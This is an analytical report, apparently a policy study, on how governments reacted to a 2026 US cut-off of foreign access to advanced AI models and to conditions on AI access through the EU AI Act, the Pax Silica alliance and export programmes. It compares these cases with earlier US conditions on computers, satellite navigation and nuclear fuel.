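OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to Blick's *OpenAI lance un nouveau modèle pour rivaliser avec Anthropic*. The company hoped to add foreign partners within a week. On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release, ending a preview for about 20 partners. The government had therefore delayed foreign customers' access by nearly two weeks, but had not taken away any access they already had.

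### Why this was not a condition

The letter of 12 June formally required only a licence, but it amounted to a withdrawal because foreign users could do nothing to keep their access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. A French bank with excellent security lost Fable 5 at the same moment as a bank with none. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog likewise describes the letter as effectively withdrawing a technology globally without warning.

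The demands were on Anthropic. It changed its safeguards and made commitments to the US government. Foreign customers then regained access to Fable 5 without having done anything. Their governments could lobby, but they had no terms to accept or reject.

The order's stated motive was partly safety, to prevent misuse by people who get around a model's safeguards, and partly security, to keep the model from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. That makes it closer to a safety measure than most American chip rules are. But it shows how countries react to a sudden loss of access, and mild safety terms should usually provoke a weaker response under the decision model above.

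The immediate damage was modest because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and its users still had Anthropic's older models and those of other companies. Some businesses had already built the new models into their work, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models stopped in the middle of tasks. But the main shock was that the United States had shown it could cut off its allies.

### The responses

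European politicians had long worried that the United States might have a "kill switch" for AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of their worst fears. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The table lists the main responses, with a dash for those that were not decisions to spend public money.

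| Place | Response after 12 June | Amount | Reason given or apparent | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | State investment in the developer Cohere, 29 October | Up to C$1.6 billion | Choice, security and control over data | Up to C$240 million for Cohere in 2024; national AI strategy of 4 June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | First two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme, 2 December | £5.1 million | National security, public services and growth | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer |
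| India | Second semiconductor programme, July | 127,500 crore rupees | Strategic autonomy | First semiconductor programme; IndiaAI Mission of March 2024 |
| Japan | Private developer Sakana releases Fugu Ultra, by 1 July | – | Freedom from export controls | – |
| South Korea | New Korean partnerships with Anthropic | – | Commercial | State-funded Korean model A.X K1 |
| France and the EU | Macron's warning; EU talks that restored access in September | – | Fear of a cut-off; cyber defence | Plan for ENISA to join Glasswing |

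Canada is the most important case because it put by far the most public money into developing models, the part of AI that the United States had cut off. The money goes to Cohere, a model developer founded in Toronto. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) says the government will pay in stages. In return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030.

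On 14 June, within two days of the cut-off, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake to "just accept this", according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*. He compared dependence on a few models to the hidden links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis and called for "redundancy and diversity". This is an argument for having several suppliers, one of which might be a Canadian company.

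Most of Canada's programme predated the cutoff, though. In 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, and in 2025 it signed an agreement with the company on using AI in public services, according to Global News. In April 2026 Cohere agreed to take over the German developer Aleph Alpha, with the backing of the Canadian and German governments. Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk* describes the deal as an explicit attempt to create a sovereign alternative to the American technology giants.

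Carney launched Canada's national strategy, "AI for All", eight days before the cut-off. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* puts its cost at $2.3 billion. The strategy included C$700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing power and C$500 million for a government fund that would buy stakes in promising AI companies, according to *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026).

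The British contracts are much smaller, and neither pays for a new British model. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says that the defence company Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run leading open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure. Both contracts make it easier to cope with losing a supplier, which is a cheap hedge and a sensible response to an event like the one in June.

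But the same contracts would make sense even without the cut-off. Being able to switch models helps a buyer negotiate prices, and Doubleword's main goal is to halve the cost of running AI. The award dates also don't show when ministers decided to spend the money. The contracts used less than 3% of the £180 million scheme, so it would be wrong to count the full amount as a response to the cut-off.

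India's approval of its second semiconductor programme within seven weeks of the cut-off is even weaker evidence of a reaction to it. Chip factories do not replace an American model that runs on American servers, and so large a programme must have taken more than seven weeks to prepare. If the cut-off had alarmed the Indian government enough to change its spending quickly, one would expect to see the change in the IndiaAI Mission, which does pay for Indian models, but the mission still had its original budget in November.

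In Japan, the visible response came from the company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a day later the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the United States.

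That can be true only of the timing and the advertising, because nobody develops a large model in a day and Z.ai and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Their share rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, since it started well over a year before the cut-off. But it shows that a government or company looking for an alternative in June could find one quickly without building anything.

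### Requests for more access

Many governments tried to regain access to the American models they had lost. The EU negotiated for months to do so. Canada was hedging rather than leaving, in the terms used earlier. It had joined Glasswing two days before launching its sovereignty strategy, and after the cut-off Carney still spoke of "a good flow of information" with Washington.

Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and announced new partnerships with Korean organisations, although South Korea might have been expected to react most strongly to the cut-off. Before the cut-off, Anthropic had already ended one global telecoms company's access to Mythos at the US government's request, and that company was apparently the Korean one on the Glasswing list. On about 18 June, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he expected the models back within days.

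The leaders of the G7 countries met in France during the shutdown, with Amodei and Altman present. Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Governments that wanted closer ties with Washington could also join American-led groups such as Pax Silica, which concerns AI supply chains.

Demand for the restricted models makes sense. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A country is worse off than before if its attackers can use the best AI but its defenders cannot, and a national model several years away does not help. A cybersecurity agency may have gained more from getting access a month earlier than from a domestic alternative.

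In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a verification programme for its most capable cybersecurity tools into three levels of access. Security professionals can apply for these levels, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Users can therefore gain access by meeting a condition again, but the US government can still overrule Anthropic. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

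### How much new spending did the cut-off cause?

The cut-off cannot have caused Canada's 4 June strategy, although it gave Carney a concrete example to support the strategy, according to The Next Web. The largest remaining amount that might be a response is the C$1.6 billion for Cohere, some of which would probably have been spent anyway. If the government had already meant to put its whole C$500 million fund for AI companies into Cohere, only C$1.1 billion would be new. If it had also planned a separate investment after the Aleph Alpha deal, the new amount would be smaller still.

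Cohere raised C$7 billion in total. Even if the government pays the full amount, about C$5.4 billion is coming from other investors, such as Nvidia, Bell and the German Schwarz Group. A company that can raise that much privately would probably have expanded even without the cut-off. But the cut-off could also have attracted some of those investors, since it gave businesses a reason to want a supplier outside the United States.

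Cohere's valuation is not a sign that the cut-off greatly increased demand for such a supplier. In early June, Outlook India put the combined company's value at around $20 billion. The October funding round valued it at C$35.7 billion. If that figure includes the C$7 billion of new money, the existing business was worth C$28.7 billion, or about $20.7 billion at June's exchange rate, so investors seem to have valued it about the same as before. This is weak evidence, because the earlier figure is rounded and many other things affect the value of an AI company.

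Carney's reasons changed more than his programme did. On 4 June he said that dependence on foreign infrastructure could expose Canadian data, bring in products that did not reflect Canadian values and put local companies at a disadvantage. He did not list losing access as a risk. Ten days later he talked about backups and diversity. In October he stressed autonomy again and said that Canada would not let people it did not know or trust decide the future of AI. He had already called on middle powers to unite against "hegemons" in a speech at Davos earlier in 2026. Given his strong views about dependence, his government would probably have put more money into Cohere at some point anyway.

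Up to early December 2026, the cut-off was used to justify much more spending than it can be shown to have caused. It most plausibly made the Canadian investment somewhat larger or earlier, but no public evidence supports attributing all C$1.6 billion to it. The link is weaker in the United Kingdom and India, and in the other places in the table the documented responses were speeches, negotiations and private business decisions.

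One reason for this is that the interruption was short. Users were without Fable 5 for about 19 days, or 5% of a year. In the decision model above, if a cut-off of that length happened every year, a domestic programme would be worth only 2.6 a year, against a cost of 15. That assumes users would have little to fall back on, whereas in June they could still use almost every other model. The EU's wait for Mythos was more serious. If the EU lost between 22% and 30% of a year's access every year, a programme would nearly pay for itself, but only if it could produce a model good enough to replace Mythos. Governments that expect longer interruptions in a real crisis have a stronger case for building their own models, but they would have had that case before June.

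CNAS had already found that many countries expected something like this, so some of the response may have come before the cut-off. Six months is a short time for governments that had not prepared to design a programme and budget for it, so any further response should start to show in 2027. One sign would be new projects appearing much faster than the earlier pace of nearly two a week. It would be a stronger sign if those projects paid for models or for ways to switch between them, since a data centre full of American chips would not have kept Fable 5 running.

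## Do conditions on market access, alliance membership and aid have the same effect?

A country that refuses a chip supplier's terms loses access to chips, which it might try to make itself. If it refuses conditions on market access, alliance membership or aid, it loses customers, partners or money, which a domestic AI programme does not directly replace. One would therefore expect these conditions to lead to less building than chip suppliers' terms do. The evidence so far fits that expectation, but it consists mostly of statements and membership lists. There is most evidence on alliances and least on aid.

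### Selling AI in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document new models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

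These duties are much closer to a pure safety condition than the American chip rules. They apply to European, American and Chinese developers alike, and their threshold is a tenth of the one in the AI Diffusion rule.

Most large American developers chose to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 as a way for developers to show compliance. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts, which suggests that the safety duties were not its main objection.

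The EU AI Act is a poor test of whether conditions lead countries to build AI, because most developers of models above its threshold are in the United States or China, which already had the largest programmes. A government whose companies dislike the Act can complain, retaliate or look for other markets, but training another model at home would not give those companies access to the European market.

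Some governments have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places extra duties on high-impact uses of AI and requires large foreign developers to appoint a local representative. South Korea funds its own models too, but the stated reasons for the A.X K1 model did not include European law.

Conditions on market access can also reduce the supply of AI to the market that imposes them. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU because of European regulation, though its complaint was mainly about data protection. If companies did this often, Europe's rules might lead it to build its own AI.

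### Europe's answer to American pressure

American officials have pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules since early 2025. In July of that year a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying part of it. Its Digital Omnibus package would postpone the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the safety duties on the largest models in place.

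It is hard to say how much of this was due to Washington. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that firms needed were late. *Allies and partners*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, links the delay to European governments' wish to revive sluggish economies, but elsewhere lists the same package among the results of Europe's fear of an American "kill switch". The economic explanation is more convincing, since a delay helps American sellers at least as much as European ones.

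In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The same week, the EU joined Pax Silica, the alliance he runs. But the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that joining contributes to the EU's own "tech sovereignty", and that the Commission had just adopted a package for that purpose, including a new law to support chip production. The EU was hedging, as the decision model predicts for a friendly power. However, the package came before the signature, so membership cannot have caused it.

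### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a technology think tank. Other counts differ by one or two, depending on whether they include the EU and Taiwan.

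Members have signed up to three texts, though few have signed all of them.

| Text | Signatories | Main content | Closest wording to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and investment security | "Trustworthy systems" are essential |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Regulation that favours growth; joint exports of AI | "Secure and trusted" AI |
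| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology; five working groups | "Misuse" of technology could endanger security |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and describes only what its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They agree that cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" is important, but each enforces its own policies. They also say that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies", which a government could quote to defend a national AI programme.

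The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is almost the opposite of a safety condition. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to explore exporting AI together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. A state that took the statement seriously would find it harder to copy the EU AI Act.

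The San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is more concrete. It defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect. One of the proposed working groups would cover security and resilience, so members may eventually have actual duties.

American officials have described the duties as stricter than the texts suggest. Soon after Qatar and the UAE joined, Helberg said that partners would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to a report carried by MEXC. The Emirati company G42 acted before seeing those standards. In February 2026 it announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42 went further than the written terms required, as it had with Huawei's equipment.

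Members describe Pax Silica as a way to gain independence together. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, said that real technological sovereignty comes from "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances", not isolation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. In India, some observers saw the alliance as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, the Carnegie Endowment reports. Joining costs much less than building a chip factory, and on this view it also protects a country, because members are less likely to have those chokepoints used against them.

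Canada put the most public money into a model developer after the June cut-off, but it is not a member of Pax Silica, so its investment in Cohere cannot be a reaction to membership terms. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the initiative, along with complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

### The draft letter on rival memberships

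In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 14 August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. The draft warned that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", according to the version of the report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

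The draft had no date and did not name China or WAICO. Washington had still not sent it later that month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. There are therefore no formal replies to report, only what governments said and did after the draft was in the news.

Kazakhstan had the most to lose because it is the only country known to have joined both groups. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It still belonged to both in October, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) attributes this to a long-standing policy of working with several powers at once. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because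 it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28% of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, so expelling it would hurt the United States too.

Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, told its parliament on 9 September that it was considering an invitation to join WAICO. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Two months later Singapore was among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, which does not ban joining other groups. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Kazakhstan did not sign, but this was probably not a punishment, since most other members did not sign either.

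The report did not deter Lithuania either. In September its foreign minister said in Washington that the country planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

Malaysia belongs to the Chinese-led WAICO, but in November its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that he was open to joining Pax Silica and did not expect Beijing to object. Under the new American chip rule, he said, if the United States forbids a company to pass chips to China, "We will observe that because that is the agreement you have with your company", according to CNA's *Malaysia’s Anwar says easier to deal with China than US*. But he said Malaysia would go on working with Chinese investors. Anwar was willing to accept a limit on what happens to American goods, but not on Malaysia's choice of partners.

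In theory, a demand for exclusivity should encourage domestic AI more than a demand for locks and user checks would, because it rules out a second supplier. The draft letter is a weak test of this because nobody had to obey it and leaving WAICO would not cut a country off from Chinese AI. Downloading Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models does not require membership, and The Next Web reports that people downloaded them three billion times in six months.

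Exclusion from Pax Silica would also do little harm by itself. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, while countries that signed only the AI Opportunity statement have made a symbolic commitment. The threat of exclusion would be much more serious if the United States made chip licences depend on membership.

### Money and training

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order in July 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which American companies jointly sell a country the chips, models, security and applications it needs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, gave details at a summit in India in 2026. According to the Atlantic Council, financing would come through the World Bank and the US government's export credit and development finance agencies. A new volunteer corps would help countries use AI in public services, and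 a "national champions" initiative would connect leading local AI companies to American technology.

The main condition is commercial, since the program exists to sell American products. The order requires each package to include cybersecurity measures, but the seller provides them. Kratsios's outline does not require recipients to test models for dangerous behaviour or restrict their use. World Bank loans normally come with environmental and social standards, but these cover issues such as pollution and the displacement of residents, not what an AI model can do.

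The national champions initiative could weaken the lobby for defensive programmes, because it gives local AI companies a reason to want American supply to continue. The country may still get a domestic AI programme, but one that increases its dependence. Malaysia is developing a sovereign AI cloud in partnership with the United States, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026), so the label "sovereign" is weak evidence of a government's motive.

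China offers training, free models and a say in AI rules. According to state media, it has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses. The Straits Times cites a report that Chinese officials offered Southeast Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for backing WAICO before its launch. China says its help respects each country's "digital sovereignty", a phrase that appeals to governments tired of American conditions. These offers do not appear to depend on any safety test, though WAICO plans to coordinate governance rules and technical standards. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, so Chinese supply is not guaranteed either.

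Southeast Asian governments have mostly tried to take both offers. WAICO's founding members included Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Brunei and Vietnam had also joined by mid-September, while Singapore and the Philippines were in Pax Silica. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026) reports that Indonesia's coordinating economy minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said these were "not two conflicting initiatives" and cited his country's work with a British-based chip company as part of a "multisource" strategy. Of these examples, that chip programme comes closest to domestic building, but Airlangga presented it as a way to diversify suppliers, not as a response to foreign conditions.

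In the Philippines, opposition has centred on land. The government has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre under Pax Silica, and critics fear it will displace farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

India, the main case in South Asia, signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and a separate AI partnership with the United States, while keeping the national programme it had started in 2024. Africa provides the least evidence. African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, three months before the order that created the American programme, so the American programme's terms cannot have prompted the proposal.

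### What it would take to measure the effect

None of this evidence measures whether a condition changed what a country built. For alliances, a researcher could test this if Washington ever sends the draft letter, by comparing new AI projects in the 35 countries that receive it with those in similar countries that don't. The CNAS index recently recorded about 1.4 new projects per country a year, which gives a rough baseline. If the 35 countries are typical, they would start about 12 projects in a quarter. That number could easily vary by 7 in either direction by chance, so only a rise of around 60% would stand out. Over a full year, they would start about 48 projects, and a rise of about 30% would stand out.

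Besides counting projects, the researcher would need budgets from before and after the letter, divided into chips, computing centres and models, and would need to know which governments had been privately warned in advance.

A useful test of the EU AI Act's effect would compare countries whose AI companies earn a lot in Europe with countries whose companies earn little there. If governments respond to the Act, the first group should change its spending or laws more. Company accounts rarely report AI sales by region, so even data on those earnings would be hard to get.

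Aid needs a different comparison, between countries that received a loan with conditions and countries that applied for the same loan but missed out for an unrelated reason, such as the lender running out of money. That would require the list of applicants and the text of the loan agreements. The agreements would also need to have different terms. If every package obliges the buyer to choose American technology and none obliges it to test a model, comparing them can't show the effect of a safety condition.

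## What happened when computers, satellite navigation and nuclear supplies came with conditions?

No country has yet built its own AI because of a foreign condition and then run it long enough to learn whether it was worth the money. Countries have done this with older technologies. The United States restricted large computers in the 1960s and nuclear fuel in the 1970s, and it controlled the navigation system that most of the world relied on when Europe decided to build another. Accounts of these cases usually focus on the countries that built their own alternatives, although more countries accepted the terms.

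### France and the American computers

In the early 1960s France wanted nuclear weapons that it alone could decide to use, while the United States wanted its allies' nuclear forces tied to NATO. According to *Les supercalculateurs*, a historian's slides on early supercomputers (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), on 1 August 1963 President Kennedy made help for France conditional on the country bringing its nuclear policy into line with American law on nuclear secrets and integrating it into NATO. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) then gave the departments that handled exports a written policy of opposing any new nuclear force outside a NATO force.

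In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk explained that officials should refuse whatever would significantly help France towards an independent nuclear force, or make the United States look like a major supplier of one, but should take equal care not to refuse anything else. He had two French requests to consider. He urged quick approval of the first, for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 agreement, because a refusal would look like breaking a promise and would barely inconvenience the French. He wanted more time on the second, for computers, which Washington had not promised to supply.

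In May 1965 the United States refused an export licence for a large computer that the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted. France could in theory have met the American condition by putting its nuclear force under NATO. But President de Gaulle was distancing France from NATO and withdrew it from the alliance's military command in 1966, so in practice the condition amounted to an outright refusal.

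De Gaulle approved Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry, in July 1966. The government merged private firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and supported it with subsidies and public orders. In October the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA buy large American computers for civilian work but not for its weapons division. A year later the CEA had a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and it added a large IBM machine in 1968, but the government still continued Plan Calcul.

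### Was the refusal the reason for Plan Calcul?

France suffered another shock between Kennedy's condition and the refusal. Bull, the leading French computer maker, had run into financial trouble, and in 1964 the American company General Electric took control of it, although the French government had first resisted the sale. People often describe the refusal as the cause of the plan, which followed fourteen months later, but the Bull takeover came before both.

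The machines the plan was meant to produce help separate the two causes. Washington had refused France a supercomputer for scientific calculation. According to Mounier-Kuhn's slides, the plan aimed for a mid-range line of business computers, with only very vague ideas for a large one. The Iris 80, near the top of CII's range, was roughly comparable to IBM's 360/60, far below the Control Data 6600. France was therefore replacing what it had lost with Bull, and hardly attempting to replace the refused supercomputer.

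Britain and West Germany also supported their computer industries, though neither had faced a refusal like the French one. West Germany began subsidising its industry in 1967, and Britain merged its computer makers into a national champion, ICL, with government money in 1968, even though its weapons designers could buy American computers. All three governments were worried about IBM. As with Norland and Estmark, much of the refusal's apparent effect on France probably disappears when France is compared with its neighbours.

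The plan survived the October compromise, but this is not strong evidence that the refusal had mattered little. By then the government had already chosen its companies and committed itself in public. The supplier had also lifted only half of its ban, and had shown that it could impose one. The refusal most plausibly made the plan easier to justify and perhaps larger, but France would probably have had some kind of national computer programme anyway.

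### What France got for its money

Many of the most important customers avoided CII, the national champion. The three largest commercial banks never bought a CII computer, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*. The military air defence command kept its IBM machines by arguing that a change would endanger national security. Civilian air traffic control had less influence and had to switch to CII's incompatible systems. The CEA insisted on the most powerful machines, whoever made them, while regional universities made do with French ones. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

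*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the government wanted to create a normal industry and avoid running a state arsenal. The government nevertheless ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

In May 1975 the government gave up the plan, which Time called a "chimera" that France had pursued for nearly nine years. It announced that CII would merge with Honeywell Bull, the successor to the company General Electric had bought. The minister responsible, Michel d'Ornano, said the merger would safeguard national independence, and French shareholders did get 53% of the new company. The contract also gave them some protection against an American withdrawal, and so gave France part of the security that its own industry had failed to provide. If Honeywell sold its computer business or moved closer to another large computer group, the French shareholders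 could buy it out and keep using its patents on the existing terms.

It was an expensive ending. The French Sénat listed these costs to the state:

| Item | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Shares bought from Honeywell | 125 |
| Operating subsidy for the merged company | 1,200 |
| CII's finances in 1975 and early 1976 | 765 |
| Finishing CII's large computers | 250 |
| Orders from the public sector | 4,000 |

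Excluding the orders, which did buy computers, the total is 2.34 billion francs, or about $550 million at the time. This covers only the cost of winding up the plan. The state had also promised to pay the new company 55% of any shortfall in public orders against the forecast, so ministries had a strong reason to buy French computers even if they didn't want to. The senators blamed officials who had concentrated on technology and neglected sales, and said the plan had wasted considerable sums and the talents of CII's staff.

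The plan did not solve the military problem either. In 1975 the French weapons programme was again trying to buy an American computer, a Control Data 7600. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explain in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the 1966 compromise still prohibited the sale. IBM, which had followed the rule, protested when it learned that a competitor might get an exception. In return for the computer, some officials wanted France to sign the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests or to be more careful about its own nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer gave the United States too little leverage for either.

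Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, recommended an exception in 1976 to let France have the 7600. He thought that a refusal might slow the French weapons programme but could not stop it. He also wrote that without the 7600, the French would combine several less powerful American computers that they already had. Nine years into Plan Calcul, the weapons designers' fallback was still to use American computers.

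By then the original condition had mostly collapsed. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how President Nixon, who valued French missiles as an extra problem for the Soviet Union, approved secret help for them in 1970. The French said this help saved them time and money. Washington asked for nothing specific in return at first, and France never put its force under NATO. France outlasted the condition by building the bomb, and its computer industry contributed little.

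### Why Europe built Galileo

The Global Positioning System (GPS) came with no conditions for users. The US armed forces ran it and provided the civilian signal free to anyone with a receiver. Until May 2000 they deliberately degraded that signal, so that a position could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. After they stopped, the United States could still deny the service in a crisis, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. In the decision model above, c was zero and p was small. The case is useful because Europeans had no burden to escape, so they could only have been reacting to American control or to commercial opportunity.

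The European Commission proposed its own system, Galileo, in February 1999. It argued that Europe should not depend on a foreign military system for transport, that GPS offered civilian users no guarantee of service, and that European companies should have a share of a growing market. The United States stopped blurring the civilian GPS signal fifteen months later, which removed the most visible complaint, but European transport ministers still approved Galileo's development in March 2002. American pressure may have helped the project. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about the security risks of a second system, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a vassal without Galileo.

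The Commission originally expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion and to be working by 2008, with private companies paying most of the cost of deploying the satellites. But few customers would pay for something that GPS provided free, and the private consortium fell apart in 2007. The EU took over the full cost, setting aside €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for the following seven years, including running costs and a smaller system that improves GPS signals over Europe. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late.

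Even so, €7 billion over seven years is only about €2 a year for each EU resident, a low price for a backup to a service on which aircraft, banks and electricity grids rely. The satellites also last for a decade or more, whereas an AI model trained at similar expense would fall behind much sooner.

Europe still uses GPS, and most new phones use both systems, so Galileo is a hedge in the sense used here. GPS has also backed up Galileo, the reverse of what Galileo's supporters had in mind. When Galileo's signals failed for almost a week in July 2019, users carried on with GPS. The United States and the EU settled a dispute over Galileo in 2004. The United States had objected that Galileo's encrypted signal would overlap with the American military signal, so that no one could jam the encrypted signal without damaging the military one. Under the agreement, the EU moved its signal, and both sides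 promised to keep their civilian services compatible.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial was enough to make both allies and rivals build alternatives, citing Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. This is true of some allies. Canada and Australia were just as exposed but kept relying on GPS, and Japan built a regional system that mainly improves GPS over its own territory. GLONASS began as a Soviet military project in the 1970s, so the blurring of the civilian GPS signal cannot explain its origin. Unlike the allies that built no system, the EU had over a dozen governments to share the cost, a space industry that wanted the work and, in France, a member that had distrusted American supply since the 1960s.

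### Nuclear fuel with inspections attached

Nuclear safeguards are the closest historical parallel to AI safety conditions. They are checks, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Their stated purpose is to prevent misuse, and most countries can comply with them.

Suppliers used to ask only for inspections of what they had sold. India showed the weakness of this in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 therefore required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material wherever it came from. The five nuclear powers recognised by treaty were exempt. Other buyers, including those with existing agreements, had about two years to comply. For a government with a long-term fuel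 contract that would not accept the new inspections, the Act amounted to a delayed withdrawal of supply, like the 90 days that the November 2026 chip rule gave data centres.

A commercial problem had already damaged trust in American supply. In 1974 the United States ran short of capacity to produce enriched uranium, the fuel most reactors use. It stopped taking new orders and made some existing contracts conditional, including those for Brazilian reactors. The following year Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with the technology to make and reprocess fuel. The United States tried to stop the deal but failed.

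The German deal also came with inspections, so Brazil's armed forces started a separate, secret enrichment programme in the late 1970s. The government announced its success in 1987. Argentina had revealed its own secret enrichment plant in 1983, and its officials said they had started work after the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for research reactors. This explanation is unusually specific, and the date of 1978 fits. But Argentina had already chosen a German reactor that ran on natural uranium in 1968, partly so that it would never need American fuel. After the 1978 Act, it therefore took an existing policy further.

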